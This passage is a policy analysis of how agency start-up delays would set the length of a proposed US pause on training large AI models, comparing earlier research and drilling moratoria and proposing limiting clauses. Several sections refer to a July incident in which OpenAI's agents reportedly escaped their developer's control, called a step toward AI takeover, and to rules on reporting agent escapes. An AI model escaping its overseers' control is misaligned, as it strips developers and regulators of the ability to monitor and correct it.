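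The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders from the first day, suspending the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and if the harm would result from causes such as help with a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order, which would require the secretary to explain the finding in writing, would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and later go to court.

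This would fix much of what went wrong in June. The secretary would have clear authority over training as well as access, and would have to publish final orders and notify Congress within three days. The secretary would still need good advice to use this power well. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can ignore the advice, and if the post were vacant, a developer could argue that an order was invalid because that consultation never happened. Congress could avoid the problem by naming CAISI's director as the first adviser.

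The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to provide what the testers asked for, which could include the training data and the model's weights. A company that released a model without cooperating would be fined at least $1 million a day.

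Ninety days is a short deadline but not an absurd one, because the Department of Energy could begin testing without first writing a general rule, and its laboratories have secure rooms and cleared staff. The bill requires developers to take part, but it doesn't require their models to pass. Within 360 days the secretary of energy would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so the program would serve partly as research for a later regulator.

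The current stopgap's ban on new projects could delay the work under either bill, even in a department that already has a budget. Energy could perhaps describe its program as an expansion of tests it already runs. The new Commerce office would find that argument harder to make, so its supporters should put an appropriation in the bill.

### Ofcom took 17 months after a long head start

The United Kingdom assigned enforcement of its Online Safety Act, which became law on October 26, 2023, to an existing regulator. Ofcom had supervised broadcasting and telecommunications since 2003. The act requires social networks, search engines and many other sites to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

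Ofcom published its first draft codes of practice two weeks after the Online Safety Act became law. It finished them in December 2024, and companies had to comply from March 17, 2025, almost 17 months after the act became law. The main protections for children took effect that July. Extra duties for the largest services were delayed further, partly because the foundation that runs Wikipedia went to court over which sites they would cover.

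An American agency could hope to finish one important rule in about seventeen months at best. Ofcom produced rules for a whole industry in that time, but it had been preparing for years. The government confirmed in December 2020 that Ofcom would get the job, and roughly 350 people there were working on online safety by the time the act passed. Ofcom paid for this work with fees it already collected for the use of radio frequencies.

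An American agency would struggle to copy that. A British government with a majority can usually count on passing its bills, so hiring early carries little risk. In Washington a bill can die in committee, and an agency can't spend its appropriation on hiring hundreds of people for a mandate that Congress hasn't approved. Commerce could still assign a few lawyers and CAISI experts to draft possible rules now. If the law never passed, the government would have lost a few months of their time.

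### Whether AI needs a regulator of its own

Britain took the opposite approach to the one Sanders and Casar propose. Its government argued in a 2023 white paper that a new AI regulator would add complexity and clash with existing expert regulators.

The usual reply is that existing agencies lack both the powers and the experts. Britain's experience supports the point about experts. In 2024 the government gave its regulators £10 million to build up their knowledge of AI, and a parliamentary committee called the sum clearly insufficient. In the United States, the June order supports both points, because BIS had to stretch its powers and looked to CAISI for expertise that CAISI could barely afford.

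An existing department would save some time, mostly at the start, even in regulating the training of frontier models, which no agency does now. It already has payroll, offices, lawyers who know how to write rules and a Senate-confirmed leader. But it would have to compete for the same few AI experts as a new department, at similar pay, and its rules would face the same reviews and lawsuits.

Congress could also give the commerce secretary emergency powers immediately and transfer them to a new department when it opens, just as it moved older agencies' powers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That would cover the most dangerous period, after the department is created in law but before it opens. But Commerce might fight to keep the powers, or Congress might lose interest in the department once the emergency powers were in place.

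| Step | New department | Existing agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Three to six months if the president is supportive | Already open, though a new office inside Commerce would need some time |
| Leadership | Acting head, then a secretary within a month or two at best | Commerce and Energy have secretaries; CAISI has only an acting director |
| Money | None under a stopgap unless Congress makes an exception | Current budgets continue, but a stopgap can block new programs |
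| First 100 employees | About 8 to 13 months | Lawyers and administrators are there already; AI experts are just as hard to hire |
| Order to one company | After opening, if an acting head has full powers | Within a day for foreigners' access; the FRONTIER Act would add training and internal use |
| First binding safety rule | 16 to 43 months once staff can start work | Also 16 to 43 months under the ordinary procedure, but work can start at once |
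| Review of every large training plan | Needs several hundred people, so probably more than two years | No agency has the power or the staff |

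## How agency delay would set the length of a pause

Under the Sanders–Casar pause, every month the new department spent waiting for money, recruits or White House approval would extend the ban on training large models by a month.

### A formula for the wait

Suppose the pause ends only when the department has both a full staff and final rules. Its length in months, counted from the signing of the law, is then

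P = O + max(S, R) + L

Here O is the time until the department opens, S and R are the times from opening until it has hired its staff and finished its rules, respectively, and L is any delay from lawsuits. The department can hire people and write rules at the same time, so "max" counts only the longer of S and R.

| Case | O | S | R | L | P | End of the pause if the president signs on July 1, 2027 |
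|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 15 months | October 2028 |
| Middle | 6 | 28 | 30 | 0 | 36 months | July 2030 |
| Slow | 12 | 40 | 48 | 12 | 72 months | July 2033 |

These inputs are invented, but the record of earlier agencies gives some idea of how likely they are.

The fast case of fifteen months is close to a minimum, because only the opening looks easy. Several departments opened within three months, though they took over existing offices. To have 500 employees a year after opening, with the first arriving in the fourth month, the department would need to hire about 66 people a month. At 25 a month it would have about 190, which would be enough only if Congress defined full staffing at that level. The fast case also allows twelve months for the rules, four fewer than the fast version of the ordinary procedure, and leaves no time to find the people who will write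 them. To meet that schedule, Congress would have to waive part of the procedure, or another agency would have to start drafting early.

The middle case assumes that hiring starts when the department opens and takes 28 months to reach 500 people, as estimated earlier. It allows 30 months for the rules, about halfway between the fast and slow versions of the ordinary procedure.

The slow case is pessimistic, but delays could be worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also took a year to open. Hiring 18 people a month would give the department 500 employees in 40 months, and the important rules in GAO's 2009 study took just over four years on average. The slow case allows one year for lawsuits, while OSHA needed seven years to replace its benzene standard. If the department went without leaders for as long as the privacy board did, O would be 60 months and the middle case would last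 90 months.

Only the fast pause would end before the November 2028 presidential election. In the middle case, a president who had no part in the law would decide how to end the pause, and in the slow case the pause would outlast that president's term.

### Where a saved month counts

A month saved before the department opens or in court always shortens the pause by a month, but faster hiring or rulemaking may not help at all. In the middle case, the rules take 30 months and staffing takes 28, so doubling the pace of hiring saves nothing and finishing the rules a year sooner saves only two months. The easiest months to save are probably the ones before opening, because a new department could lose seven months waiting for its first appropriation, and Congress can prevent that with a single sentence.

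Slow hiring could lengthen the pause far more than fast hiring could shorten it. If the department hired 12.5 people a month instead of 25, it would need 65 months to reach 500, and the middle pause would last 71 months instead of 36. Below about 7.5 hires a month, the department would never reach 500, and the pause would become permanent without anyone having voted for that.

This problem disappears if the exit condition requires only rules. A September 3 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described a pause "until a federal regulator has established safety rules" and did not mention staff. Under that wording, slow hiring would matter only if it delayed the rules, and the pause could still end after 36 months. Under the "fully staffed" condition that Stan reported, the pause would last almost three years longer.

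Using averages in the formula also underestimates the likely length of the pause, because either task can run late and the pause lasts until both are done. Suppose hiring is equally likely to take 20 or 36 months, and the rules 22 or 38, so the averages are still 28 and 30. If the two are independent, the longer task takes 22, 36, 38 or 38 months in the four equally likely combinations, an average of 33.5 rather than 30. The true difference is probably smaller, because a hostile president or a shortage of money would slow both tasks at once.

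### The queue after the pause

When the pause ended, companies would still need charters before they could train, and they would presumably all apply on the same day.

Suppose 12 applications arrive, and each takes 30 person-months to review, for example ten people working for three months. That makes 360 person-months of work, so 60 reviewers would need six months. In the middle case, the last company would get its answer 42 months after the president signed the law.

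The order of review would matter because sixty reviewers in teams of ten could handle only six applications at a time. Six of the 12 companies would get a decision after three months and the rest after six months. A three-month head start is valuable in an industry that releases stronger models every few months, and the companies in the second group would suspect favoritism. To treat the companies equally, the department could announce all 12 decisions on the same day, but then the first six would wait three months after their reviews were finished.

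Companies would also need final approval before releasing a model to the public, Roll Call reports, so each model would come back for a second review. Suppose training takes three months and the second review is half as much work as the first, so a team of ten needs six weeks for it. The first new models would then reach the public about 43 and a half months after the signing. The last of the 12 would follow three months later, more than ten months after the pause officially ended.

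The department could also fall behind permanently. If companies submitted 12 new plans a year, first reviews would take 360 person-months a year and second reviews another 180. The department would need 45 reviewers to keep up. If it had only 20, they could supply 240 person-months a year, so the queue would keep growing and companies would in effect face a pause. People who can judge a training plan are the hardest to hire, so a department might well have 500 employees and only 20 such reviewers.

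### Who decides that the department is ready

Whether an agency is fully staffed depends on how many people it is supposed to have. If the total is the number of positions in its budget, an administration can request a tiny budget and fill every job within months. If it is the number the secretary considers necessary, the secretary can keep raising it. A court might instead ask whether the department has enough people to do its work, but judges would then have to estimate how many engineers it takes to review a training plan.

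The current administration doesn't want such a department. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed principles in early September that advise against creating regulators just for AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick co-hosted the effort. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that Trump's task force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be. The task force will presumably report early in 2027, and it would be surprising if it asked for a cabinet department.

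A president who opposes an agency normally withholds money and staff from it. Under this pause, doing so would also keep American companies from training new models, and Trump considers AI a race that the country has to win. He would do better to set the department up quickly. He could name an acting head, have the department adopt a few short rules, and announce that it was fully staffed with 80 people. A president who wanted the pause to last could leave posts empty and blame the delay on the Senate or background checks.

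A president might also bargain over the timing, by hinting to companies that the department would be ready sooner if they did him a favor. Marcus warns that the proposal would leave room for authoritarians "to play games with the rules." He doesn't single out the exit condition, but it would be easy to manipulate, because a president could always give an innocent explanation for a vacancy.

A cruder way out is to leave the pause in force and prosecute nobody. A law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it took effect on January 19, 2025. The next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Apple and Google had removed the app from their stores but restored it in February, after the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties, and Trump kept extending the reprieve for the rest of the year. AI companies would take a bigger risk by relying on such a promise,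 because their employees could go to prison. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so the next president might decide to prosecute.

Sanders's earlier data center bill avoids arguments about readiness because its moratorium would end with an event anyone could verify. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which construction could resume only after Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium." But the president could veto that legislation, and just over a third of either chamber could then keep the moratorium in place by sustaining the veto. Congress has also failed to pass any general AI law so far, so this condition might take even longer to meet than the one in the newer bill.

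### Who could go to court

An idle AI company could easily get a court to hear its case, because it could show what each month of waiting cost. But the Supreme Court held in 2004 that judges can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action. A judge could set a deadline for a rule that the statute required, but could not order the president to nominate a secretary or make engineers accept the department's job offers.

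People who thought the pause had ended too early would have a harder time in court. A federal plaintiff must show a concrete injury of its own, and a fear of advanced AI that everyone could share probably doesn't count. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors and groups who sued hadn't shown that those decisions injured them. The justices never considered whether the decisions were right. An AI safety group that challenged a premature declaration of readiness could lose in the same way. A state government might have a better chance, for instance if it could show that it would have to spend money protecting its own computers.

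Lawsuits are more likely to shorten a pause than to preserve it, and supporters can't rely on the courts to catch a president who cheats.

It also matters who has the power to end the pause. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can review whether a secretary's finding was reasonable, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the act doesn't apply to the president's own decisions. If the bill let the president certify that the department was ready, opponents would have very few legal grounds to challenge the certification.

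### If a court strikes down the rules

Including L in the formula assumes that the pause continues while a court reviews the rules, but the pause could instead end when the department issues them. Three companies could then receive charters and start training, and ten months later a judge could find that the department ignored an important comment.

A judge who strikes down a rule normally treats it as if the agency had never issued it. On that view the exit condition was never met, so the pause resumes and companies have to stop any training runs in progress. But a company could argue that the pause ended for good when the department issued the rules, and that nothing in the statute revives it. If that argument succeeded, the company would be bound only by its charter and the permanent ban, with no general safety rules in force.

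The judge could also leave the rules in force while the department repairs them, as federal appeals courts often do when the flaw looks fixable and removing the rule would be very disruptive. This seems the most likely outcome, since the judge would otherwise have to stop the industry at once or let it train without rules. If the judge did throw out the rules and the pause resumed, 12 months would be an optimistic estimate of the delay, because the department might have to publish a new proposal and collect comments again.

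Whether the pause returns if a court strikes down the rules would also determine who sues. If it does return, the large developers will defend even rules they hate, and a safety group that thinks the rules are too weak will have a reason to challenge them, provided it can find a plaintiff who can show an injury. If companies would instead be left free, the developers will have a strong reason to challenge the rules as soon as the pause ends. Congress could settle this with one sentence in the bill, but no published account of the bill mentions one.

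### Whether delay is a cost or a safeguard

For the bill's supporters, a late department is only an inconvenience, because nobody would be building anything dangerous during the pause. Sanders (2026) argues in *Pause AI Development NOW* that companies that admit they are losing control of their technology shouldn't be allowed to make it more advanced. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated July's breakout of OpenAI's agents and considers it more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects "extremely rapid advances" within six months and isn't sure there will be another warning. In the middle case, the department would take six months just to open, so if she is right, a regulator without a pause would miss the most important period.

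In a letter to AI companies, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also cites a call by the companies' own scientists for a "pause button." More than 1,000 of them signed that appeal in July. But they asked the international community to build a way to pause, which is different from asking one country to pause immediately until an agency is staffed.

Supporters can also argue that a pause gives companies a reason to want the department to succeed. Banks and payday lenders had little to lose when Senate Republicans kept the consumer bureau without a director. During an AI pause, developers would probably lobby senators to confirm the secretary quickly, urge Congress to fund the department, and share evidence with its rule writers. That could remove months of delay that most new agencies can't avoid.

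This argument is right about speed, but companies would want quick rules rather than good ones, and they might offer the department a ready-made set of weak ones. The companies in second and third place would be the most impatient. Existing models would stay on sale, so the company with the best one would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted, while saving what it would have spent on training the next.

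Marcus prefers a different test for ending the pause, which he takes from Anthony Aguirre. Developers could build more powerful systems only after showing "a capable independent authority," with high assurance, that they can control them. This would give companies a much better incentive, since they could end their wait by making their systems safer, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill they could do so only by helping an agency get organized. Delay would still be a problem, because somebody has to build such an authority and nobody yet knows how to demonstrate control with high assurance.

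Critics see the wait as a ban without an end date. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, says in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families, while many of the worst dangers remain speculative. He wants safety work to continue alongside development. Some of the risks are hard to call speculative after the July incident, in which agents escaped. But he is right that the lost benefits grow with every month. If a better model would have helped find a cancer drug in 2029, a pause that lasts until 2033 because the department is slow to hire would lead to deaths the drug could have prevented.

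The other main objection is that China would get ahead. Trump has made it repeatedly, and *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) calls it the main argument against regulation. Some Democrats share it. Discussing the proposed data center moratorium in an op-ed, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), Sam Liccardo of California wrote that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century.

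The strength of this objection depends on P. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep improving at their present pace. They would be six months ahead at the end of the fast pause, 27 months ahead at the end of the middle one, and 63 months ahead at the end of the slow one. They would probably slow down, though, because they have fewer advanced chips and learn partly by copying American models. Even so, a country might accept the risk of a 15-month pause but not a 72-month one, and Congress won't know which it will get when it votes.

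Sanders answers that the two countries should negotiate. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes his comparison with Ronald Reagan, who "had to sit down with Gorbachev" to agree on nuclear weapons. The precedent is encouraging in that they signed a treaty in December 1987, less than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, but the talks had begun in 1981 and took about six years, as long as the slow pause.

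A long pause would also weaken over time, as better training methods let developers do more below the limit of 10^25 operations. If the number of operations needed for a given ability halves every year, then after 15 months a developer could stay just under the limit and match a model that would have needed about 2.4 times the limit when the pause began. After 72 months, it could match one that would have needed 64 times the limit. The permanent ban would still cover some dangerous traits in these smaller models, but the pause would no longer stop companies from building systems far more powerful than those it was meant to halt.

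The length of the pause would depend on budgets, confirmations and comment periods, which have nothing to do with whether anyone has learned to control the technology. Yet the bill's supporters and critics both tend to talk as if the pause would last until AI was safe. A three-year pause is valuable if safety researchers use the time to solve hard problems, but an efficient department might end it before they do. This is a reason to tie the end of the pause to evidence about the systems, even if such evidence is harder to define than a number of employees.

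### A slow regulator with no pause

Most other proposals for an AI regulator would let companies keep working while the agency gets started. The harm from delay is then harder to see, but it is large because AI advances quickly.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and the best AI models scored below 1%. By November the foundation had verified a model's score of 100%, though on a setup adapted to that model.

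Suppose a regulator had started work on a rule in March, based on what models could do then. Even on the fast schedule, the public would still have been commenting on the proposal in November, and the rule would not have taken effect until July 2027.

A single test is weak evidence about how dangerous a model is, and a high score on puzzles doesn't mean the model can run a laboratory. Forecasts that address the question directly are more alarming. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said it expected AI able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. That date may be too early.

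If the forecast holds and there is no pause, a department founded in July 2027 would finish its first rules in October 2028 at the earliest, after AI systems had taken over much of the research the rules were meant to govern. In the middle case, it would finish them in 2030. A pause could delay the automation of that research, at least in the United States, but a law signed in mid-2027 might come too late to prevent what the forecasters expect that year.

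In June, the government improvised an 18-day shutdown, which *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes. Without a pause, officials could do something similar while a new regulator was hiring, but they would be reacting to products that companies had already finished. A model that a company trains and uses only internally could speed up research for months before federal officials heard of it.

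## Earlier pauses that waited for rules, and ways to limit the wait

The pause lengths of 15, 36 and 72 months in the last section are based on invented inputs. But governments and scientists have halted other work until rules existed, and those pauses lasted from under five months to half a century.

### Gene splicing, 1974–76

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that a gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumor virus might infect people. They wanted the experiments to wait until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain the organisms. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines. The moratorium was voluntary, but scientists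 seem to have kept to it.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with precautions graded by risk. Safer experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria, and a few stayed off limits. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. Many researchers had waited only the seven months until Asilomar. Others had to wait longer for the weakened bacteria, which scientists at the conference expected within weeks but which took about a year to develop.

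The biologists moved quickly because they understood the experiments and wanted to get back to them. Wanting to resume work also gave them a reason to underrate the danger, and AI companies would have a much stronger one. The biologists' haste did little harm. NIH loosened the guidelines over the years as the work proved safer than people had feared, and proposed replacing them entirely only in its *Request for Comment* (2026), nearly 50 years later.

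### Virus research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Researchers might, for example, make a flu virus spread more easily to learn how it could evolve. On October 17, 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause would last until the government adopted a policy on these studies, which was "expected to occur in 2015," as quoted in Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now*.

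The pause lasted 38 months. A board of outside experts delivered its recommendations in May 2016, halfway through, and the government spent the other half turning them into a procedure. The White House told agencies what a review process should look like on January 9, 2017, days before a new president took office. The health department took another 11 months to write its own framework, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the day the framework came out. The pause lasted longer than the 36 months in the middle case for AI, even though the government didn't have to found a department or defend a rule in court.

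The review that followed the long wait was also fairly limited. Only the health department set up a review process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Its panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*.

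The scope of the pause was never entirely clear. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought were affected, and later exempted some of those projects. The Congressional Research Service couldn't establish which of the 36 projects first identified were ultimately paused. People still argue about a bat coronavirus study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that NIH reportedly concluded was outside the pause.

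### Virus research again, from 2025

President Trump started a second pause on May 5, 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a policy that the Biden administration had finished in 2024 and that was due to take effect on May 6.

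The 120 days ran out on September 2, 2025, without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. He heard disputes about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. Another possible reason is that the same White House office was writing the administration's AI policy.

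The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 28, 2026, almost 11 months late. It bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and lets borderline ones go ahead after review. But the pause continues until agencies have issued guidance on carrying out the policy and a new independent review body exists. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, confirmed in August that the affected projects were still suspended.

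Agencies got 90 days to set up the review body. The policy gives 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the policy's expected effective date. Even on that schedule, the pause would last 18 months, more than four times the period the original order allowed for the policy.

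This is the most worrying precedent for the Sanders–Casar bill, because the president wanted the rules and the task was small. The condition for ending the pause also grew, from a finished policy to a policy, guidance and a working reviewer. Trump could change it because the pause was based on his own order. A president couldn't rewrite a statute that way, but could get a similar result by reading "fully staffed" more strictly.

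After the pause, research institutions will need their own review panels, with at least five qualified members, before their borderline proposals can move forward. The national body should then review each project within 90 days "to the extent practicable." AI companies waiting for charters might face a similar second wait.

Critics on both sides have also objected to the pause's scope. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, argued in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order defined the research poorly and could stop a broad range of experiments. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who wants strict limits, complained that it stopped too little. When NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025, the list included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi but almost no virus research, and he believes NIH staff had failed to report the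 dangerous projects. A vague pause on AI could likewise stop harmless work and miss the work it was meant to stop.

### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On May 28, 2010, five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order in June because Interior hadn't explained why one disaster justified stopping all 33 affected rigs. In July the department issued a new order with more evidence behind it. It was to expire on November 30, but Interior Secretary Ken Salazar could end it earlier if he found drilling safe enough. He did so on October 12, shortly after the department announced an interim final rule on well safety. In all, the moratorium lasted about four and a half months.

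Interior then took just as long to approve a well of the kind the moratorium had stopped. It approved the first on February 28, 2011. Oil companies complained of a "permitorium." The regulator was short of staff and being reorganized as the government broke up the Minerals Management Service. But part of the delay had nothing to do with the agency, because companies had to show that they could contain a blowout in deep water, and the equipment wasn't ready until early 2011.

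An AI company could be in the same position if the department required it to prove that it could control a model before anyone had invented a way to prove this. In that case, hiring more reviewers wouldn't help.

### New nuclear plants in California, since 1976

In June 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Utilities sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the law. The federal government was supposed to start collecting the waste in 1998 but has never opened a permanent repository, so the condition is still unmet after 50 years.

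Neither the utilities nor California could meet the condition. Federal officials could, but they lost nothing when a plant in California went unbuilt, and Nevada fought hard against the site they had chosen. Many of the law's supporters opposed nuclear power, so they were in no hurry.

| Pause | Exit condition | Who had to meet it | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | Biologists and NIH | 7 months for many experiments, 23 until the guidelines | Asilomar conference, then NIH guidelines |
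| Gain-of-function funding, October 2014 | A federal policy | White House and health department | 38 months | Health department's review framework |
| Gain-of-function order, May 2025 | A new policy, later also guidance and a review body | White House science office, then the funding agencies | More than 15 months by August 2026 | Still in force in August 2026 |
| Deepwater drilling, May 2010 | A set date, or an earlier decision by the interior secretary | Interior Department | 4.5 months, then 4.5 more until the first permit | Secretary's decision |
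| California nuclear plants, June 1976 | A federally approved way to dispose of waste | Federal government | 50 years so far | Nothing yet |

Oil companies waited the least and had the most influence over the officials who could end their pause. The biologists of 1974 could largely end their own. Virologists had little political influence, and California's utilities depended on a government that had other priorities. AI companies are rich and well connected, so an AI pause might end sooner than the virus pauses did.

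Five cases are too few to prove this, and they differ from an AI pause. None of them required building a whole department first. The virus pauses affected a few dozen projects and stopped only federal funding, whereas the AI pause would make a major industry's central activity a crime. The cases also can't show whether a pause made anyone safer, since nobody knows which accidents would have happened without it.

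### Europe postponed the duties instead

The European Union was similarly unready to apply its AI Act, but the delay there left companies free to operate. The act's main duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The private bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act.

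Lawmakers therefore postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, through an amendment that took effect six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The European Commission had first proposed that the duties start when the standards arrived, and no later than those dates, but companies find a fixed date easier to plan around.

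The delay gives companies 16 more months to sell hiring systems without meeting the act's requirements. Under a pause, a 16-month delay would have kept them from selling those systems at all. Companies pushed for the European delay, and they would push just as hard to shorten an American pause. If the department fell behind, Congress might amend the law to let companies resume work without rules.

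### A moratorium that only Congress can end

Sanders's Senate bill, S. 4214, would halt data center construction and upgrades until Congress enacts a long list of protections. Only Congress could end the moratorium, so ending it would not require waiting for an agency.

The list is ambitious. The government would have to review and approve AI products before their release. Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and make companies share the wealth AI creates. New data centers would have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and nearby communities would have to be able to reject them. Even the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would satisfy at most the requirement for product review.

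The list may have little legal effect, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could end the moratorium with a single sentence and ignore the other requirements. The list would mainly give opponents of such a repeal something to cite. If Congress does nothing, the moratorium continues, much as in California. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the aim as giving democracy "a chance to catch up," but the bill sets no deadline for Congress to do so.

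The moratorium could also end too soon. A law requiring federal approval of AI products would count toward ending it from the day the law was enacted, even if the government had not yet hired anyone to approve them. The Sanders–Casar bill protects against that by keeping the moratorium going until the department is in place.

S. 4214 handles enforcement better because the energy secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites from the start, so the moratorium wouldn't depend on a regulator that didn't exist yet. But companies could keep training models in the data centers they already had.

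### Clauses that would limit the wait

Congress could set an end date for the AI pause, say 18 months after enactment, with the option to extend it by vote. Slow hiring of engineers alone could then no longer keep the pause in place for years. Cambridge, Massachusetts, took this approach with gene splicing in 1976. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, extended the halt for another three while a panel of residents studied the matter, and then passed its own safety rules.

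Renewal votes work less well when politics changes. Congress renewed a ban on new oil leases off most of the US coast every year for more than 25 years by attaching it to spending bills. It let the ban lapse in 2008, after gasoline prices reached a record, although drilling was no safer that summer than the year before. The president would also have to sign each extension of an AI pause, so Trump could end the pause with a veto. Companies that knew the pause would expire whether or not the department was ready would no longer need the department to succeed, and might prefer it to be weak when they resumed training.

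Default standards in the statute would address that last problem. If the department had no rules by the end date, companies would have to follow standards Congress had already written, such as having outsiders test whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, constantly monitoring AI agents and reporting every escape by an agent within three days. Congress used a harsh default in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste. If a standard was late, companies couldn't put the waste it was meant to cover in landfills. The agency met the final deadline in 1990.

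A lenient default would have the opposite effect, because companies would do better under it than under the department's rules and so would have an incentive to stall the department. Even a strict default would become outdated. Tests that Congress chose in 2027 might miss the most dangerous abilities of a model from 2029, so the default standards should expire too, perhaps after a year.

Giving an existing agency temporary authority would cover the months before the department opens. The Commerce Department, for instance, could enforce the pause and permit limited work that makes existing models safer. The drilling moratorium ended quickly partly because a regulator already existed to write the emergency rule. But Commerce also promotes American exports, so it might grant exceptions freely.

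Arguments about whether the department is "fully staffed" would be easier to settle if the secretary had to certify by a set date that it met listed criteria. The criteria could include final rules, 45 qualified reviewers and one complete practice review of an existing model. The secretary would have to publish the evidence so that a court could check it.

Presidents can still get the answer they want. In 1981 Congress made military aid to El Salvador conditional on regular certifications that its government was making progress on human rights. President Reagan signed the first one in January 1982, a day after American newspapers reported that Salvadoran soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at El Mozote. Congress could ask its auditor, the GAO, to check the AI department's readiness, but it couldn't let the GAO decide when the pause ends, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that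 an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The bill would also have to specify what happens if the secretary certifies nothing by the deadline, or the pause would again have no end.

Lifting the pause in stages, as the biologists did at Asilomar, would let the department allow easy cases before it had settled the hard ones. It could first allow specialized models, such as those that forecast weather, and then general models trained with up to 10^26 operations, ten times the bill's threshold. Its first reviewers would gain experience on less dangerous systems.

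This approach is weak because someone has to rank the risks in advance. A biologist knows which virus she is about to modify, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Companies would also claim the safest possible category for their projects. The department could test each model partway through training and stop the run if the results were worse than the company had predicted.

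Licensed private auditors could relieve the shortage of reviewers, because they aren't bound by federal pay limits. In the earlier example, reviewing 12 training plans a year required 45 government reviewers. If auditors did those reviews and officials spent a tenth as long checking each one, the department would need about five people for this work.

But government has to license the auditors first, which can also cause delays. The EU relies on licensed private bodies to approve many medical devices. When it tightened its rules in 2017, too few of them qualified in time, and in 2023 lawmakers extended the deadlines for existing devices to as late as 2028. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. One such auditor, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of a French company that turned out in 2010 to be filling breast implants with industrial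 silicone. The AI department could reduce this conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

Several of these clauses would work better together. Commerce could enforce the pause from the first day, and smaller models could resume after a year under licensed auditors. If the secretary hadn't certified the department by month 18, strict default standards would replace the pause unless Congress voted to extend it. In the middle case, that would shorten the pause from 36 months to 18. For the remaining 18 months, the country would rely on auditors and on standards Congress wrote before anyone knew what the new models could do.
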